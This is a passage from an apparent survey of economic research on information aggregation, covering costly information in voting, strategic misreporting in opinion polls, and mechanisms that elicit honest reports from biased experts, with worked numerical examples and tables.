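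Such guesses can considerably reduce a group's accuracy. If four members who vote at random join seven who have signals of precision 0.7, accuracy falls from 87 to 82 percent. The earlier experiments on abstention found much less uninformed voting, perhaps because informed participants in those experiments knew the truth for certain.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one group bought too much information and the other too little. The freedom to abstain may be part of the reason. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an experiment by Großer and Seebauer in which compulsory voting gave people more incentive to acquire information than voluntary voting did.

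### Polls and markets when information is costly

A poll can encourage voters to inform themselves by showing them that the race is close. *Elections with Opinion Polls* (Gomberg and Hoshino, 2024) models voters who can learn about both the right choice and how others are likely to vote. Learning takes effort in proportion to the expected reduction in their uncertainty, measured by entropy. They can therefore study the options carefully when the race is close and ignore them otherwise.

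If $\lambda$ is the unit cost of information and a correct result is worth 1, the electorate chooses correctly with probability

$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{1+e^{1/\lambda}}$$

in the only symmetric equilibrium where voters learn anything. This probability does not depend on the size of the electorate, the prior or the majority required. The formula also holds for an electorate of one, so a million voters with a poll are exactly as accurate as one voter deciding alone. The benefit of combining more signals and the harm from free-riding cancel out. (If the prior favours one option too strongly, this equilibrium does not exist and nobody learns anything.)

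Polls still help large electorates when the two options are about equally likely to be right. At $\lambda = 1$, the electorate is right 73 percent of the time with a poll and about 65 percent without one. The model assumes that the poll accurately reflects how people will vote.

In Gomberg and Hoshino's model, a poll makes voters work hardest to inform themselves near a tie, so the better candidate is more likely to be the narrow winner. This conflicts with how political scientists often study elections. They compare candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike.

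The cost of information affects prediction markets differently. In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2026) studied a market where traders take turns forecasting a security's value. Each trader can buy a signal before forecasting and earns money by improving on the previous forecast. The alternative is a poll that averages the traders' opinions after they receive their information.

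A market can fail to find the answer even when its traders jointly know it. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, each of two traders sees a different coin, and a security pays 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. Whatever a trader sees, the probability of a match is still one half to her, so both traders forecast 0.5 and neither learns anything from the other's forecast. An ordinary poll would also give 0.5.

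If one trader finds it worthwhile to buy even a weak signal, her forecast changes and the other can learn from it. Galanis and Mikhalishchev proved that for any security that pays a different amount in every state, the market's forecast reaches the true value in every equilibrium once information is cheap enough, whatever the traders knew at the start. A slight fall in cost can turn a market that may fail into one that always succeeds, while a poll improves only gradually as cost falls. With some securities that pay the same amount in several states, such as the one on matching coins, the market can still fail for some priors at any positive cost.

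## Truthful answers in opinion polls

People who answer an opinion poll inform someone else's decision, whereas committee members make the decision themselves. *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) describes how heavily American presidents have relied on private polls since Franklin Roosevelt. Ronald Reagan polled before, during and after his inauguration, and John F. Kennedy kept his results in a safe at his brother's house. If respondents know that a politician will use their answers to choose a policy, they have a reason to give whatever answer moves that policy towards the one they want.

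Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, showed that everyone may answer honestly in a small poll but not in a large one. In their model, the policymaker can choose any point on a scale, so each answer moves the policy only a little, and less as the poll grows. In the committee straw polls discussed earlier, by contrast, one report could swing a verdict.

### Why honesty fails in large samples

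Suppose a city council is choosing how much to restrict traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1. It wants the restriction to equal the share of days with bad air, $\theta$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each poll respondent has noticed the air on one random day, so her signal is "yes, it was bad" with probability $\theta$. A respondent with bias $b$ wants a restriction of $\theta + b$. Cyclists have a positive bias and drivers a negative one. The council and the respondents each lose the square of the distance between the restriction chosen and the one they want.

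If all $n$ respondents answer honestly and $k$ of them say "yes", the council's best choice is its expected value of $\theta$, which is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is the share of "yes" answers after adding one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no", which represent the council's prior. Changing one answer from "no" to "yes" raises the restriction by $1/(n+2)$.

Now take a cyclist with bias $b$ and a "no" signal, and suppose that everyone else is honest. If she is honest too, the council's choice equals the expected value of $\theta$ given all $n$ signals. Her ideal is higher by $b$, so the restriction will on average be too low for her by $b$. If she lies, it rises by $1/(n+2)$ and differs from her ideal by $1/(n+2) - b$. The remaining uncertainty about $\theta$ adds the same amount to her expected loss in both cases. She is therefore honest only if

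$$b^2 \le \left(\frac{1}{n+2} - b\right)^2$$

Expanding the square and cancelling $b^2$ leaves

$$\frac{1}{n+2} \ge 2b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \le \frac{1}{2b} - 2$$

The condition does not depend on how many others say "yes", so the respondent does not need to guess their answers. A cyclist with a "yes" signal has no reason to lie, because that would lower the restriction. Likewise, a driver with a "no" signal has no reason to lie, because that would raise it.

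With eight respondents, one answer moves the restriction by 0.1. If a cyclist with a bias of 0.05 has a "no" signal, an honest answer leaves the restriction 0.05 lower than she wants and a lie makes it 0.05 higher, so she is indifferent. With nine respondents, a lie would make it only 0.041 higher than she wants, which is closer than honesty would get her, so she lies.

| Bias of every respondent | Largest honest poll | Typical error of the policy |
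|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 498 | 0.02 |

The errors in the table are root mean squares. They follow from a formula in *Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013), which gives the expected squared error after $n$ honest answers as $1/(6(n+2))$. In the largest honest poll, the expected squared error equals $b/3$, so the respondents' bias limits what the council can learn, however many people it asks. If the council polls 1,000 cyclists who all have a bias of 0.05, there are equilibria in which eight of them answer honestly and the council ignores the rest, but none in which nine do so.

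Galeotti and colleagues call this a congestion effect, because each additional honest respondent makes honesty less attractive to the others. As long as people like a policy less the further it is from their ideal, and each additional signal adds less to what the policymaker knows, a lie can overshoot the liar's ideal only if few others have answered. The effect therefore does not depend on the uniform distribution or the squared loss. Morgan and Stocken proved that honest polls have a finite maximum size under similarly general assumptions about preferences.

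### Centrists and extremists

Real respondents differ in how biased they are. In Morgan and Stocken's model of a large poll, centrists, whose ideals are close to the policymaker's, answer truthfully. Extremists give the answer that suits their ideology, whatever their signals. In the traffic example, committed cyclists always say "yes" and committed drivers always say "no".

As the poll grows, a respondent must be ever closer to the policymaker to count as a centrist, and the share of centrists falls towards zero. But their number grows without limit, so the policymaker eventually learns the state. Large elections work similarly in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, where a shrinking share of voters supplies all the information.

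To see how both things can happen, suppose that biases are spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.2 and that the council knows each respondent's bias. It can then ignore the extremists and count only the centrists' answers. Let $m$ be the number of centrists. The honesty condition means that their biases can be at most $1/(2(m+2))$ in either direction, and the share of respondents within that distance of the council is five times as large as the distance itself. In a poll of $n$ people, this gives

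$$m(m+2) = 2.5\,n$$

The number of centrists therefore grows roughly with the square root of the sample size, so a poll with a hundred times as many respondents gets about ten times as many honest answers.

If the council does not know who is a cyclist and who is a driver, it has to count every answer. The two camps offset each other on average, but the exact number of committed cyclists in the sample is a matter of chance. In a poll of 1,000, this kind of variation gives the number of "yes" answers a standard deviation of about 16, which obscures what the centrists are reporting. An approximate calculation for the same spread of biases gives these results:

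| Respondents | Honest, biases known | Typical error | Honest, biases unknown | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 | 0.06 | 130 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 499 | 0.02 | 2,900 | 0.05 |
| 10 million | 4,999 | 0.006 | 62,000 | 0.02 |

More people answer honestly when the council cannot see their biases, but the resulting policy is less accurate. When the council has learned little from everyone else, a respondent's own signal changes her view of the right policy more, so the signal can outweigh a larger bias. For comparison, 1,000 honest answers would reduce the typical error to 0.013.

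Knowing respondents' ideologies would therefore help the council, but it cannot rely on asking for them. If it counted only people who described themselves as moderates, a committed cyclist would call herself a moderate and say "yes". It would need evidence that respondents cannot easily fake, such as party registration or car ownership.

### When the policymaker is isolated

Morgan and Stocken found that a large poll fully reveals the state only if some respondents have ideal policies very close to the policymaker's.

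Even a policymaker in the middle of the spectrum may have no respondents whose views are close enough to hers for them to answer honestly. Suppose half the city are cyclists with a bias of 0.2 and half are drivers with a bias of −0.2, and the council's position is midway between them. A respondent whose bias exceeds one sixth in either direction will not answer honestly even if she is the only person polled. Cyclists therefore always say "yes" and drivers always say "no", so the council learns nothing however many of them it asks.

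One remedy is to let policymakers with opposite biases read the same answers. Suppose a respondent cares equally about the policies of two neighbouring cities. Given the same facts, one council wants a restriction 0.1 higher than she does, and the other wants one 0.1 lower. If she answers each council privately, an honest poll can have at most three respondents. If both councils see the same answer and are equally well informed, a lie that moves one council towards her ideal moves the other away from it. Under the condition derived by Galeotti and colleagues, she can then be honest in a poll of any size, because the condition depends on the average bias of her audience, which matches hers. A published poll may therefore get more honest answers than a secret one if its readers disagree with one another.

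### Correcting the results

Pollsters usually treat the share of "yes" answers as an estimate of the truth and calculate a margin of error from the size of the sample. Morgan and Stocken showed that the estimate and the margin of error are both wrong if respondents answer strategically, and constructed estimators that account for strategic answers.

In the poll of 1,000 people whose biases the council cannot see, about 130 are centrists, 435 always say "yes" and 435 always say "no". If the air is bad on 80 percent of days, about 104 centrists say "yes", for a total of 539. Someone who took the answers at face value would conclude that the air is bad on 54 percent of days, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The correct estimate subtracts the 435 people who always say "yes" and divides the remaining 104 by 130, which gives 80 percent. Dividing by 130 instead of 1,000 also magnifies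 the sampling error, so the correct margin is about 24 points.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the council knows the number of extremists. If the sample happened to include 450 committed cyclists instead of 435, the estimate would be 12 points too high. The margin of 24 points allows for this kind of chance variation, but not for a wrong belief about the population. An ordinary poll with a suspiciously even result may therefore contain a strong message that nobody can interpret with confidence.

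### Polls and referendums

The council could instead let residents decide by referendum. Morgan and Stocken compared polls with referendums when only two policies are possible. They found that citizens convey some information by voting in a referendum but may be unable to convey any credibly in a poll.

Suppose a city council polls residents on whether to ban cars from the city centre. The council wants a ban if the air is bad on more than half of days, and every resident wants one if it is bad on more than 40 percent of days. If a large poll were very informative, the council would be undecided only when the true share of bad days was close to 50 percent. A single answer could change the decision only in that case, and every resident would then want the ban, so they would all say "yes" whatever air quality they had observed.

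In a referendum nobody interprets the votes, and the ban passes if it gets a majority. A large referendum has an equilibrium in which residents with "yes" signals vote for the ban and those with "no" signals do so one time in six. If the air is bad on 40 percent of days, the point at which residents are undecided, the ban gets 0.4 + 0.6/6, or exactly half the votes. It therefore passes when residents want it and fails when they don't. The votes are informative because residents can adjust how they vote until the tie occurs at that point. They can't do this in a poll, because the council reinterprets the answers so that the close cases are always the ones where the council is undecided.

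The referendum uses the residents' information to serve the residents' goals. A council that disagrees with them may prefer to decide with less information.

### Candidates who read the polls

In *Polling games and information revelation in the Downsian framework*, Meirowitz (2005) studied poll respondents who try to influence election platforms. Two candidates care only about winning, and neither knows exactly where the median voter stands. A pollster asks a random sample of voters for their ideal policies, and both candidates see the results before choosing their platforms.

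Both candidates take the same position, their best guess of the median voter's, so to respondents they act like a single policymaker who responds to the poll. Meirowitz found that honest answers are an equilibrium only in special cases.

This is true even if the candidates see only the median answer. The median is strategyproof when it directly determines the result, but candidates treat it as evidence about a larger population and combine it with what they already believe. Suppose they expect the median voter to be at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and choose a platform halfway between 50 and the median answer. A respondent whose ideal is 60 gets a platform of 55 if her honest answer is the median. If she says 70 and her answer is still the median, she gets her ideal platform of 60.

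Meirowitz also considered polls that ask only which party or candidate people prefer. The answers cannot convey a respondent's exact ideal policy, but such a poll has equilibria that reveal something about voters' preferences. Some respondents name a candidate they will not vote for, so the results need careful interpretation. For example, a voter slightly to the left of centre might say she supports the right-wing candidate if she expects both platforms to be too far left.

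The same equilibria exist when the poll asks respondents for their precise ideal positions and the candidates see the average or all the answers. Every respondent then claims to hold one of the two most extreme positions, so the poll makes the public look completely polarised. The coarse question conveys as much information as the precise one in these equilibria, and nobody is likely to mistake its answers for exact measurements of opinion.

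### Surveys of an unknown population

Respondents may exaggerate even if the policymaker only wants to satisfy them. *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents* (Kawamura, 2007) studies a decision-maker who sets one policy for everyone to maximise their total welfare. A resident who wants slightly more spending on public health has a reason to ask for far more, just as when the policymaker averages the answers.

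Unlike a fixed averaging rule, however, the decision-maker is free to interpret the answers and will discount claims that she expects to be exaggerated. Moderate answers then lose their use. Suppose residents' ideal spending levels are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Everyone loses the square of the distance between actual spending and her ideal, and a survey offers four answers: much less, slightly less, slightly more and much more. The boundary between "slightly more" and "much more" lies above 50 by

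$$\frac{25}{2n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of residents. With a single resident the boundary is at 75, so the four answers divide the scale evenly. With ten residents it is at 51.3. A resident who wants 52 can raise expected spending to 50.1 by answering "slightly more" or to 52.6 by answering "much more", and the second is closer to what she wants. With 100 residents the boundary is at 50.1, and almost nobody gives a moderate answer.

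Kawamura proved that as the group grows, every informative equilibrium approaches one in which people choose between two answers. The disadvantage of offering only two answers also shrinks, which may explain why large consultations often ask people only whether they agree or disagree.

Anonymity can also help. Suppose a teacher asks students how difficult her lectures should be, and each student wants somewhat easier lectures than the teacher thinks best for them. If she taught them one by one, they would all understate their ability. When she has to set one level for the whole class, the strongest students worry that it will be too easy for them, which partly offsets their incentive to understate. Kawamura found that when students want much easier lectures than the teacher thinks best, the gain from more honest answers can outweigh the loss from teaching them all at the same level.

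Two answers are enough in the spending example because the decision-maker already knows how preferences are distributed. Kawamura (2013), in *Eliciting information from a large population*, studied surveys meant to discover that distribution and found that the decision-maker cannot identify it even with an arbitrarily large sample.

For example, in one town 60 percent of residents want to spend 55 and 40 percent want to spend 45. In another, 60 percent want to spend 90 and 40 percent want to spend 10. The average preferred amount is 51 in the first town and 58 in the second, but in a large survey 60 percent of respondents in each town will ask for much more and 40 percent for much less.

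A smaller sample gives each respondent more influence and less reason to exaggerate, so a decision-maker has to choose between more answers and less exaggerated ones. Kawamura showed that, contrary to ordinary statistical advice, a decision-maker who knows less about the population may prefer a smaller sample. This is because someone with weak prior beliefs responds strongly to a few answers, and respondents who expect a strong response have less need to exaggerate.

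### Influencing who turns out

Respondents in a pre-election poll may also try to influence other voters. If voting takes effort, supporters of the trailing candidate have more reason to vote than supporters of the leader, because each of their votes brings the result closer to a tie. Economists call this the *underdog effect*, and it gives respondents an incentive to make their own candidate look weak.

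Luxen (2020), in *Polls and Elections*, analysed this incentive in a large election between candidates A and B. Voters know whom they prefer but not which candidate is more popular. If voters take the poll at face value, a supporter of A who claims to support B encourages other supporters of A to vote and discourages supporters of B. Supporters of B have the same reason to name A. But if everyone lied, voters would learn to infer the opposite of what the poll showed, and each respondent would then want to tell the truth. Luxen proved that the poll conveys no information in any equilibrium.

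An extension of the model assumes that a fixed share of respondents always tell the truth. The poll is informative only if this share is above one half. If 60 percent of voters support A, for example, and 70 percent of respondents are truthful while the rest lie, A gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54 percent, in the poll. The poll correctly shows A ahead but understates the lead.

Burke and Taylor (2008), in *What's in a poll?*, found that honest answers are possible if the electorate is small and voting takes almost no effort. In an electorate of three split two to one, the majority benefits when everyone knows the split, because the minority voter may then not vote. An honest poll can therefore increase welfare by saving that voter wasted effort. If the electorate is large or voting takes a lot of effort, respondents again have an incentive to lie and an honest equilibrium does not exist.

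These results conflict with Jo's model, described earlier, in which everyone answers a pre-election poll truthfully. Many of Jo's voters want whichever candidate suits the state of the world, so they benefit when others are better informed. In the models of Luxen and of Burke and Taylor, voters' preferences are fixed, and more information for one side hurts the other.

The importance of the poll being uninformative depends on whether all voters face the same cost of voting. In a model by Jacob Goeree and Jens Großer, they do, and an accurate poll raises the minority's turnout until both candidates are equally likely to win. The majority would be better off with a worthless poll. Luxen assumes that costs vary from voter to voter and finds a weaker underdog effect, which narrows the winner's margin but almost never changes the result of a large election. On the eve of the 2016 Brexit referendum,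 polls put support for remaining in the European Union at 51 percent, and some commentators later suggested that overconfident supporters had stayed at home. In Luxen's model, such polls should not have changed the outcome. Many governments still worry about the influence of polls. Luxen cites a survey of 133 countries in which 60 percent banned their publication for some period before an election.

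### Do respondents really lie for strategic reasons?

People do give pollsters false answers, but often for reasons unrelated to policy or turnout. To support the claim that respondents are not always truthful, Luxen cites one work on false answers about voting intentions and two on the Bradley effect, the suspected tendency of some white voters to tell pollsters falsely that they will vote for a Black candidate because they do not want to seem prejudiced. It is named after Tom Bradley, who led the polls for governor of California in 1982 and lost. A respondent who wants to impress an interviewer may misreport in a different direction from one who wants to change a policy, so evidence of the Bradley effect gives little support to theories of strategic answers.

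The evidence on turnout is mixed as well. Several laboratory experiments have found an underdog effect. But Luxen also describes an experiment by Marina Agranov and colleagues that found none. Its results suggest that people like to vote for the winner. If so, respondents can help their candidate by telling the truth, which makes her look strong. Another experiment, by Esteban Klor and Eyal Winter, found that close polls increased turnout more among the majority than among the minority, because people misjudged how likely their votes were to matter.

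Many people also dislike lying. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, participants received a signal and messages from two others before deciding whether to contribute to a shared project. The messages were largely truthful even though the senders had an incentive to lie. The Cypriot students who exaggerated freely under averaging were bargaining over a number and could see it change, which is very different from answering a stranger's questions about the facts.

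Even a weak dislike of lying could keep respondents honest in a large poll, where a lie brings little benefit. If everyone else is honest, the cyclist with a bias of 0.05 and a "no" signal can move the restriction by exactly 0.05 by lying in a poll of 18 people, which removes the whole loss that her bias causes. With 1,000 respondents, her lie removes only 4 percent of that loss. The temptation to lie is therefore greatest in medium-sized polls, and a national survey may be safer than the theory implies. Consultations with a few dozen firms or interest groups seem more vulnerable, since each participant has a noticeable influence and a clear stake in the result.

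## Learning the truth from many biased advisers

The city council in the polling example could only believe its biased respondents or ignore them. A decision-maker often has other options, such as choosing which advisers may talk to one another, comparing their reports, or announcing in advance how she will use those reports. How much she then learns depends mainly on whether her advisers all have evidence about the same fact or each know a different part of the answer.

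### Experts who share a bias

In *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts*, Wolinsky (1999) studied a yes-or-no decision on which all the experts have the same bias. Suppose a health ministry consults six experts about approving a vaccine. Each has run one independent test, which was equally likely to come out favourable or unfavourable. If $S$ tests are favourable, approval is worth $S - 3.1$ to the ministry and $S - 4.2$ to each expert, while rejection is worth nothing to anyone. The ministry therefore wants to approve if at least four tests are favourable, while the experts want at least five.

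If all six experts reported honestly, the ministry would approve with four favourable reports. An expert's report would then matter only if exactly three of the other five tests were favourable. The total would be three or four, and she opposes approval in both cases, so she reports an unfavourable test whatever she found. If every expert does this, the reports contain no information, and the ministry rejects the vaccine because it expects only three favourable tests. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (Cabau and Li, 2022) gives a general version of this argument. If the experts' preferences differ from the decision-maker's by more than the value of one signal, separate reports never change the decision.

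The ministry does better if the experts can talk. If all six meet, they recommend approval when at least five tests are favourable, and the ministry follows their advice. But Wolinsky found that a decision-maker can learn even more by letting experts talk only within smaller groups.

Suppose the ministry splits the experts into two groups of three and approves a vaccine only if both groups recommend it. A group's recommendation then matters only if the other group is in favour. If each group recommends approval whenever at least two of its three tests are favourable, a group expects the other to have 2.25 favourable tests on average when the other recommends approval. A group with two favourable tests therefore expects a total of 4.25, just above the 4.2 that the experts require, and recommends approval. A group with one expects 3.25 and does not. The ministry therefore approves some vaccines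 with only four favourable tests, which the experts would have rejected if they had all met.

Wolinsky also found that if the decision-maker can commit to a rule, she can sometimes get her best outcome in all but one state. In the example, the ministry could collect separate reports and promise to approve if at least four are favourable or if none is. An expert who hides a favourable test then changes the decision in two cases. If three other tests are favourable, she prevents an approval that would cost her 0.2. If no other test is favourable, she causes an approval that costs her 3.2. The first case is ten times as likely as the second, but the loss in the second is 16 times as large, so she reports honestly. An expert with an unfavourable test has no reason to lie either.

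| How the experts report | When the ministry approves | Ministry's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | Never | 0 |
| After all six have talked | At least five favourable tests | 0.22 |
| In two groups of three | At least two favourable tests in each group | 0.35 |
| Separately, under the promised rule | At least four, or none | 0.39 |
| Ministry sees every test | At least four | 0.43 |

The promised rule requires the ministry to approve a vaccine that has failed all six tests. This happens only once in 64 cases, but the ministry would then badly want to break its promise.

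### Proof and a second reader

The decision-maker may not need such a promise if the experts can prove some of what they know. In Wolinsky's model, they can prove only the kind of result that goes against their bias, and they prefer to hide it. Cabau and Li considered the opposite case. Suppose experts who want the vaccine rejected can document an unfavourable test, perhaps with records of a side effect, but cannot prove a favourable one. Anyone with an unfavourable test shows it, so the ministry can infer that the others had favourable ones. In equilibrium, the ministry learns all the experts' information.

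A second decision-maker can also make advisers honest, as the earlier example with two city councils showed. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose one city manager will build a solar plant only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be cost-effective, while another requires only a 25 percent chance. The experts want both cities to build if the chance is at least 50 percent.

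Suppose five experts each have a signal that is correct with probability 0.7, and the plant is equally likely to be cost-effective or not. If only the cautious manager reads their reports, she needs four favourable ones to build. An expert with an unfavourable signal can change her decision only if three of the other four signals are favourable. In that case he wants her to build, so he lies. But if the other manager also reads the reports, the lie might instead persuade that manager to build when four of the five signals are unfavourable. Given his own unfavourable signal, the expert thinks this case is more likely than the one where lying helps. Building in this case would also be a worse mistake than not building in the other, so he tells the truth. Feddersen and Gradwohl found that this works only if the experts report simultaneously. If they speak in turn, they again convey nothing.

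### Many experts with noisy evidence

Advisers may also be biased about some parts of a decision and not others. Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, showed that experts with noisy evidence can never reveal all their information, but that the resulting loss shrinks to zero as the number of experts grows, even if they all have large and similar biases.

Valsecchi (2018) explains in *Learning from Experts* that the decision-maker has to limit what she asks each adviser, so she gives up some evidence that could have reduced the noise. Suppose she must set spending on roads and schools. Half of her advisers want too much spent on roads but are unbiased about schools, and the other half want too much spent on schools but are unbiased about roads. Each has separate evidence on both. If she asks each adviser only about the subject on which that adviser is unbiased,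 she gets honest answers but loses half of the evidence. With two advisers, she must then base each budget on a single noisy estimate, but with 200 she can average 100 estimates for each budget, and losing the other 100 hardly matters.

Rubanov (2025), in *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders*, constructs an equilibrium that approaches full revelation exponentially fast as the number of senders grows. The senders' biases can be almost as large as the whole range of possible states, and each sender needs only two messages. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) shows that when senders have noisy signals and disagree with the receiver in some states, each message must convey almost no information once there are many senders. The receiver may still learn the truth, because many weak messages can together be strong evidence.

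### Checking a report against the majority

If advisers have evidence about the same fact, the decision-maker can check their reports against one another. Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite showed in *Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (2008) that occasional checks can make advisers report honestly, even if each adviser wants one particular action regardless of the truth.

An army commander wants to attack if the enemy is weak. His field officers have some information about the enemy's strength, but they may prefer to avoid battle regardless. He asks each officer whether the enemy is strong or weak, and which action the officer would prefer. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, he follows the majority's assessment of the enemy. Otherwise, he picks one officer at random. If that officer's assessment agrees with the majority's, the commander does what the officer prefers. If not, he chooses an action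 at random.

Suppose there are nine officers with signals of precision 0.9, a strong enemy and a weak one are equally likely, and no officer ever wants to fight. An officer who has seen a weak enemy can prevent an attack by reporting a strong one only if the other eight officers are evenly split, which happens 0.46 percent of the time. If the commander picks her for scrutiny, an honest report agrees with the majority about 90 percent of the time and a lie only about 10 percent. Agreement guarantees that there is no attack, while disagreement leaves it to a coin toss, so a lie reduces her chance of avoiding battle by about 40 percentage points. She is therefore honest if

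$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 0.0046 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{9}\times 0.40$$

This requires the commander to scrutinise someone at least 9.4 percent of the time. The same calculation for other groups gives these results:

| Officers | Precision | Scrutiny needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 9.4% |
| 21 | 0.9 | 0.03% |
| 101 | 0.6 | 92% |
| 301 | 0.6 | 23% |
| 501 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

As the number of advisers grows, each is less likely to be checked, but her chance of changing the majority's assessment falls much faster. Gerardi and colleagues proved that the loss from checking therefore shrinks to zero as the group grows, even if each adviser's information is poor.

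Checking whether an officer agrees with the majority does not always give her a reason to report honestly. Suppose the enemy is weak with a prior probability of 0.9, and each officer's signal is correct with probability 0.6. An officer who sees signs of a strong enemy still thinks it is weak with probability 0.86, so she expects an honest majority to say "weak" and does best to say the same. For large groups, Gerardi and colleagues therefore use a more complicated reward. The scrutinised officer's chance of getting her way depends on both her own report and what the reports as a whole indicate, and the commander sets these chances so that the officer does best by reporting what she saw.

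The commander does not need to know what his officers want, because an officer's stated preference matters only when he rewards her. But he needs a lower bound on the precision of their signals. If he sets it too low, he only scrutinises them more often than necessary. Small groups of officers cannot gain much by colluding, because a small group, like a single officer, is unlikely to change the majority.

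The scheme also has untruthful equilibria. If all nine officers always report a strong enemy, the commander never attacks, and any officer he scrutinises agrees with the majority. The officers prefer this equilibrium to the honest one because they always get what they want. Gerardi and colleagues leave open whether a modified scheme could rule it out. They also warn that free-riding could be a serious problem if information is costly.

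*Motives and implementation* suggests that advisers' desire to have their own recommendations accepted may help produce the right public decision. If advisers care only about making the right decision, every procedure has an equilibrium that fails to reach the best decision their information allows. But if each adviser also wants his own recommendation accepted, there is a procedure whose only equilibrium outcome is that best decision.

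### Two advisers who know different things

Advisers' reports cannot be checked against one another if each adviser knows something that the others' evidence has no bearing on. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chief executive deciding whether to launch a product. The marketing manager knows about demand and the production manager knows about costs, so the chief executive cannot use either report to check the other.

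In their numerical example, each manager's signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the state is the sum of the two signals. Launching is worth the state to the chief executive, so she wants to launch only if the sum is positive and does not mind either way if it is zero. It is worth the state plus 3 to each manager, so both always want to launch. If a single manager knew both signals, he would report whatever made a launch most likely, and the chief executive would learn nothing. With two managers, she can use the following rule:

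| Sum of the reports | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this sum | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Probability that she launches | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Contribution to her average gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/27 | 2/27 |

Suppose the marketing manager's signal is −1 and he considers reporting 0. The production manager's signal has three equally likely values:

- If it is −1, the lie raises the reported sum from −2 to −1, and she rejects the product either way.
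- If it is 0, the lie raises the sum from −1 to 0, and she launches. The true state is −1, so this is worth 2 to him.
- If it is 1, the lie raises the sum from 0 to 1, and the probability of a launch falls from 1 to 1/3. A launch would have been worth 3 to him, so he loses 2.

The gain and the loss cancel, so he has no reason to lie. They also cancel for a manager with a signal of 0 who considers reporting 1. Every other lie, including any understatement, makes a manager worse off. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the chief executive gains 4/27 on average, or about 0.15, instead of nothing. If she could see both signals, she would gain 4/9.

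The decision-maker often rejects a good product even though everyone wants to launch it. These rejections deter exaggeration, because a manager who overstates his signal might push the total too high and get the product rejected.

Best and colleagues also found a slightly better rule that uses the individual reports as well as their sum. Its average gain is 10/63, or about 0.16. The chief executive always launches after reports of −1 and 1, but only three times in seven if both managers report 0. This gives a manager with a signal of −1 less reason to claim a 0, so the chief executive can launch more often, five times in seven, when the sum is 1. To keep managers with a signal of 0 honest, she never launches when both reports are 1.

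### Punishing excessive agreement

For large populations, Best and colleagues divide a fixed amount of information among more and more senders. Each of $N$ senders has an independent signal $s_i$ with an average of zero, and the state is

$$\omega = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ keeps the variance of the state constant however many senders there are. Accepting is worth $\omega + r$ to the receiver and $\omega + b$ to the senders, with $b$ greater than $r$. When $\omega$ is between $-b$ and $-r$, the senders want her to accept but she would rather reject.

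They proved that, as the population grows, the best rule approaches one that depends only on the total of the reports. The receiver accepts if the reported state is within a middle range and rejects otherwise. If the senders' bias is so large that no such rule would help her, she always rejects. She does not need to know who reported what, because each sender in a large population knows almost nothing about the others' reports or the state.

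The limits of the middle range have to make the senders honest. A slight exaggeration matters only if the state is very close to one of the limits. At the lower limit it gains an acceptance, and at the upper limit it loses one. If the variance of the state is 1 and $\phi$ is the density of the normal distribution, the gain and the loss cancel when

$$\phi(\underline{\omega})(\underline{\omega}+b) = \phi(\bar{\omega})(\bar{\omega}+b)$$

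where $\underline{\omega}$ and $\bar{\omega}$ are the lower and upper limits. With $r = 0$ and $b = 1$, for example, the receiver does best by accepting between −0.51 and 1.96. The state is about six times as likely to be near the lower limit as near the upper one, but an acceptance is worth about six times as much to the senders at the upper limit.

The results below are for three sizes of bias, with $r = 0$. A receiver who always knew the state would gain 0.40 on average.

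| Senders' bias | Gain if the senders get their way | Gain under the best rule | Range she accepts | Chance of rejection at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.39 to 2.60 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 | −0.51 to 1.96 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.65 to 1.53 | 6.3% |

Rejecting proposals when the reported total is very high deters lies with little loss, because such totals are rare when everyone is honest but relatively much more likely when someone exaggerates. However, the receiver then turns down the proposals that would benefit everyone most, and her gain stays below what it would be if she knew the state, however large the population.

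Dewan's rule that a defendant should be acquitted if the vote to convict is unanimous also penalises agreement, but in that setting unanimity is a sign that the ruler has captured the court. In the model of Best and colleagues, by contrast, everyone reports honestly, and the receiver rejects proposals she knows are excellent.

If the senders have different known biases, the receiver should pay more attention to the less biased ones. In an example with two groups of equal size, she is more likely to accept if the good news comes mainly from the group with the smaller bias. She still rejects if both groups report very good news, which is unlikely to happen.

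Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, studied the best rule for a fixed-size committee that is biased towards one option and whose members have two-valued signals about the same fact. According to Best and colleagues, a middle range is again best if the bias is large, so a jury biased towards conviction should acquit when too many jurors report evidence of guilt. If the bias is small, it can be best to let the committee decide.

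### Added and divided information

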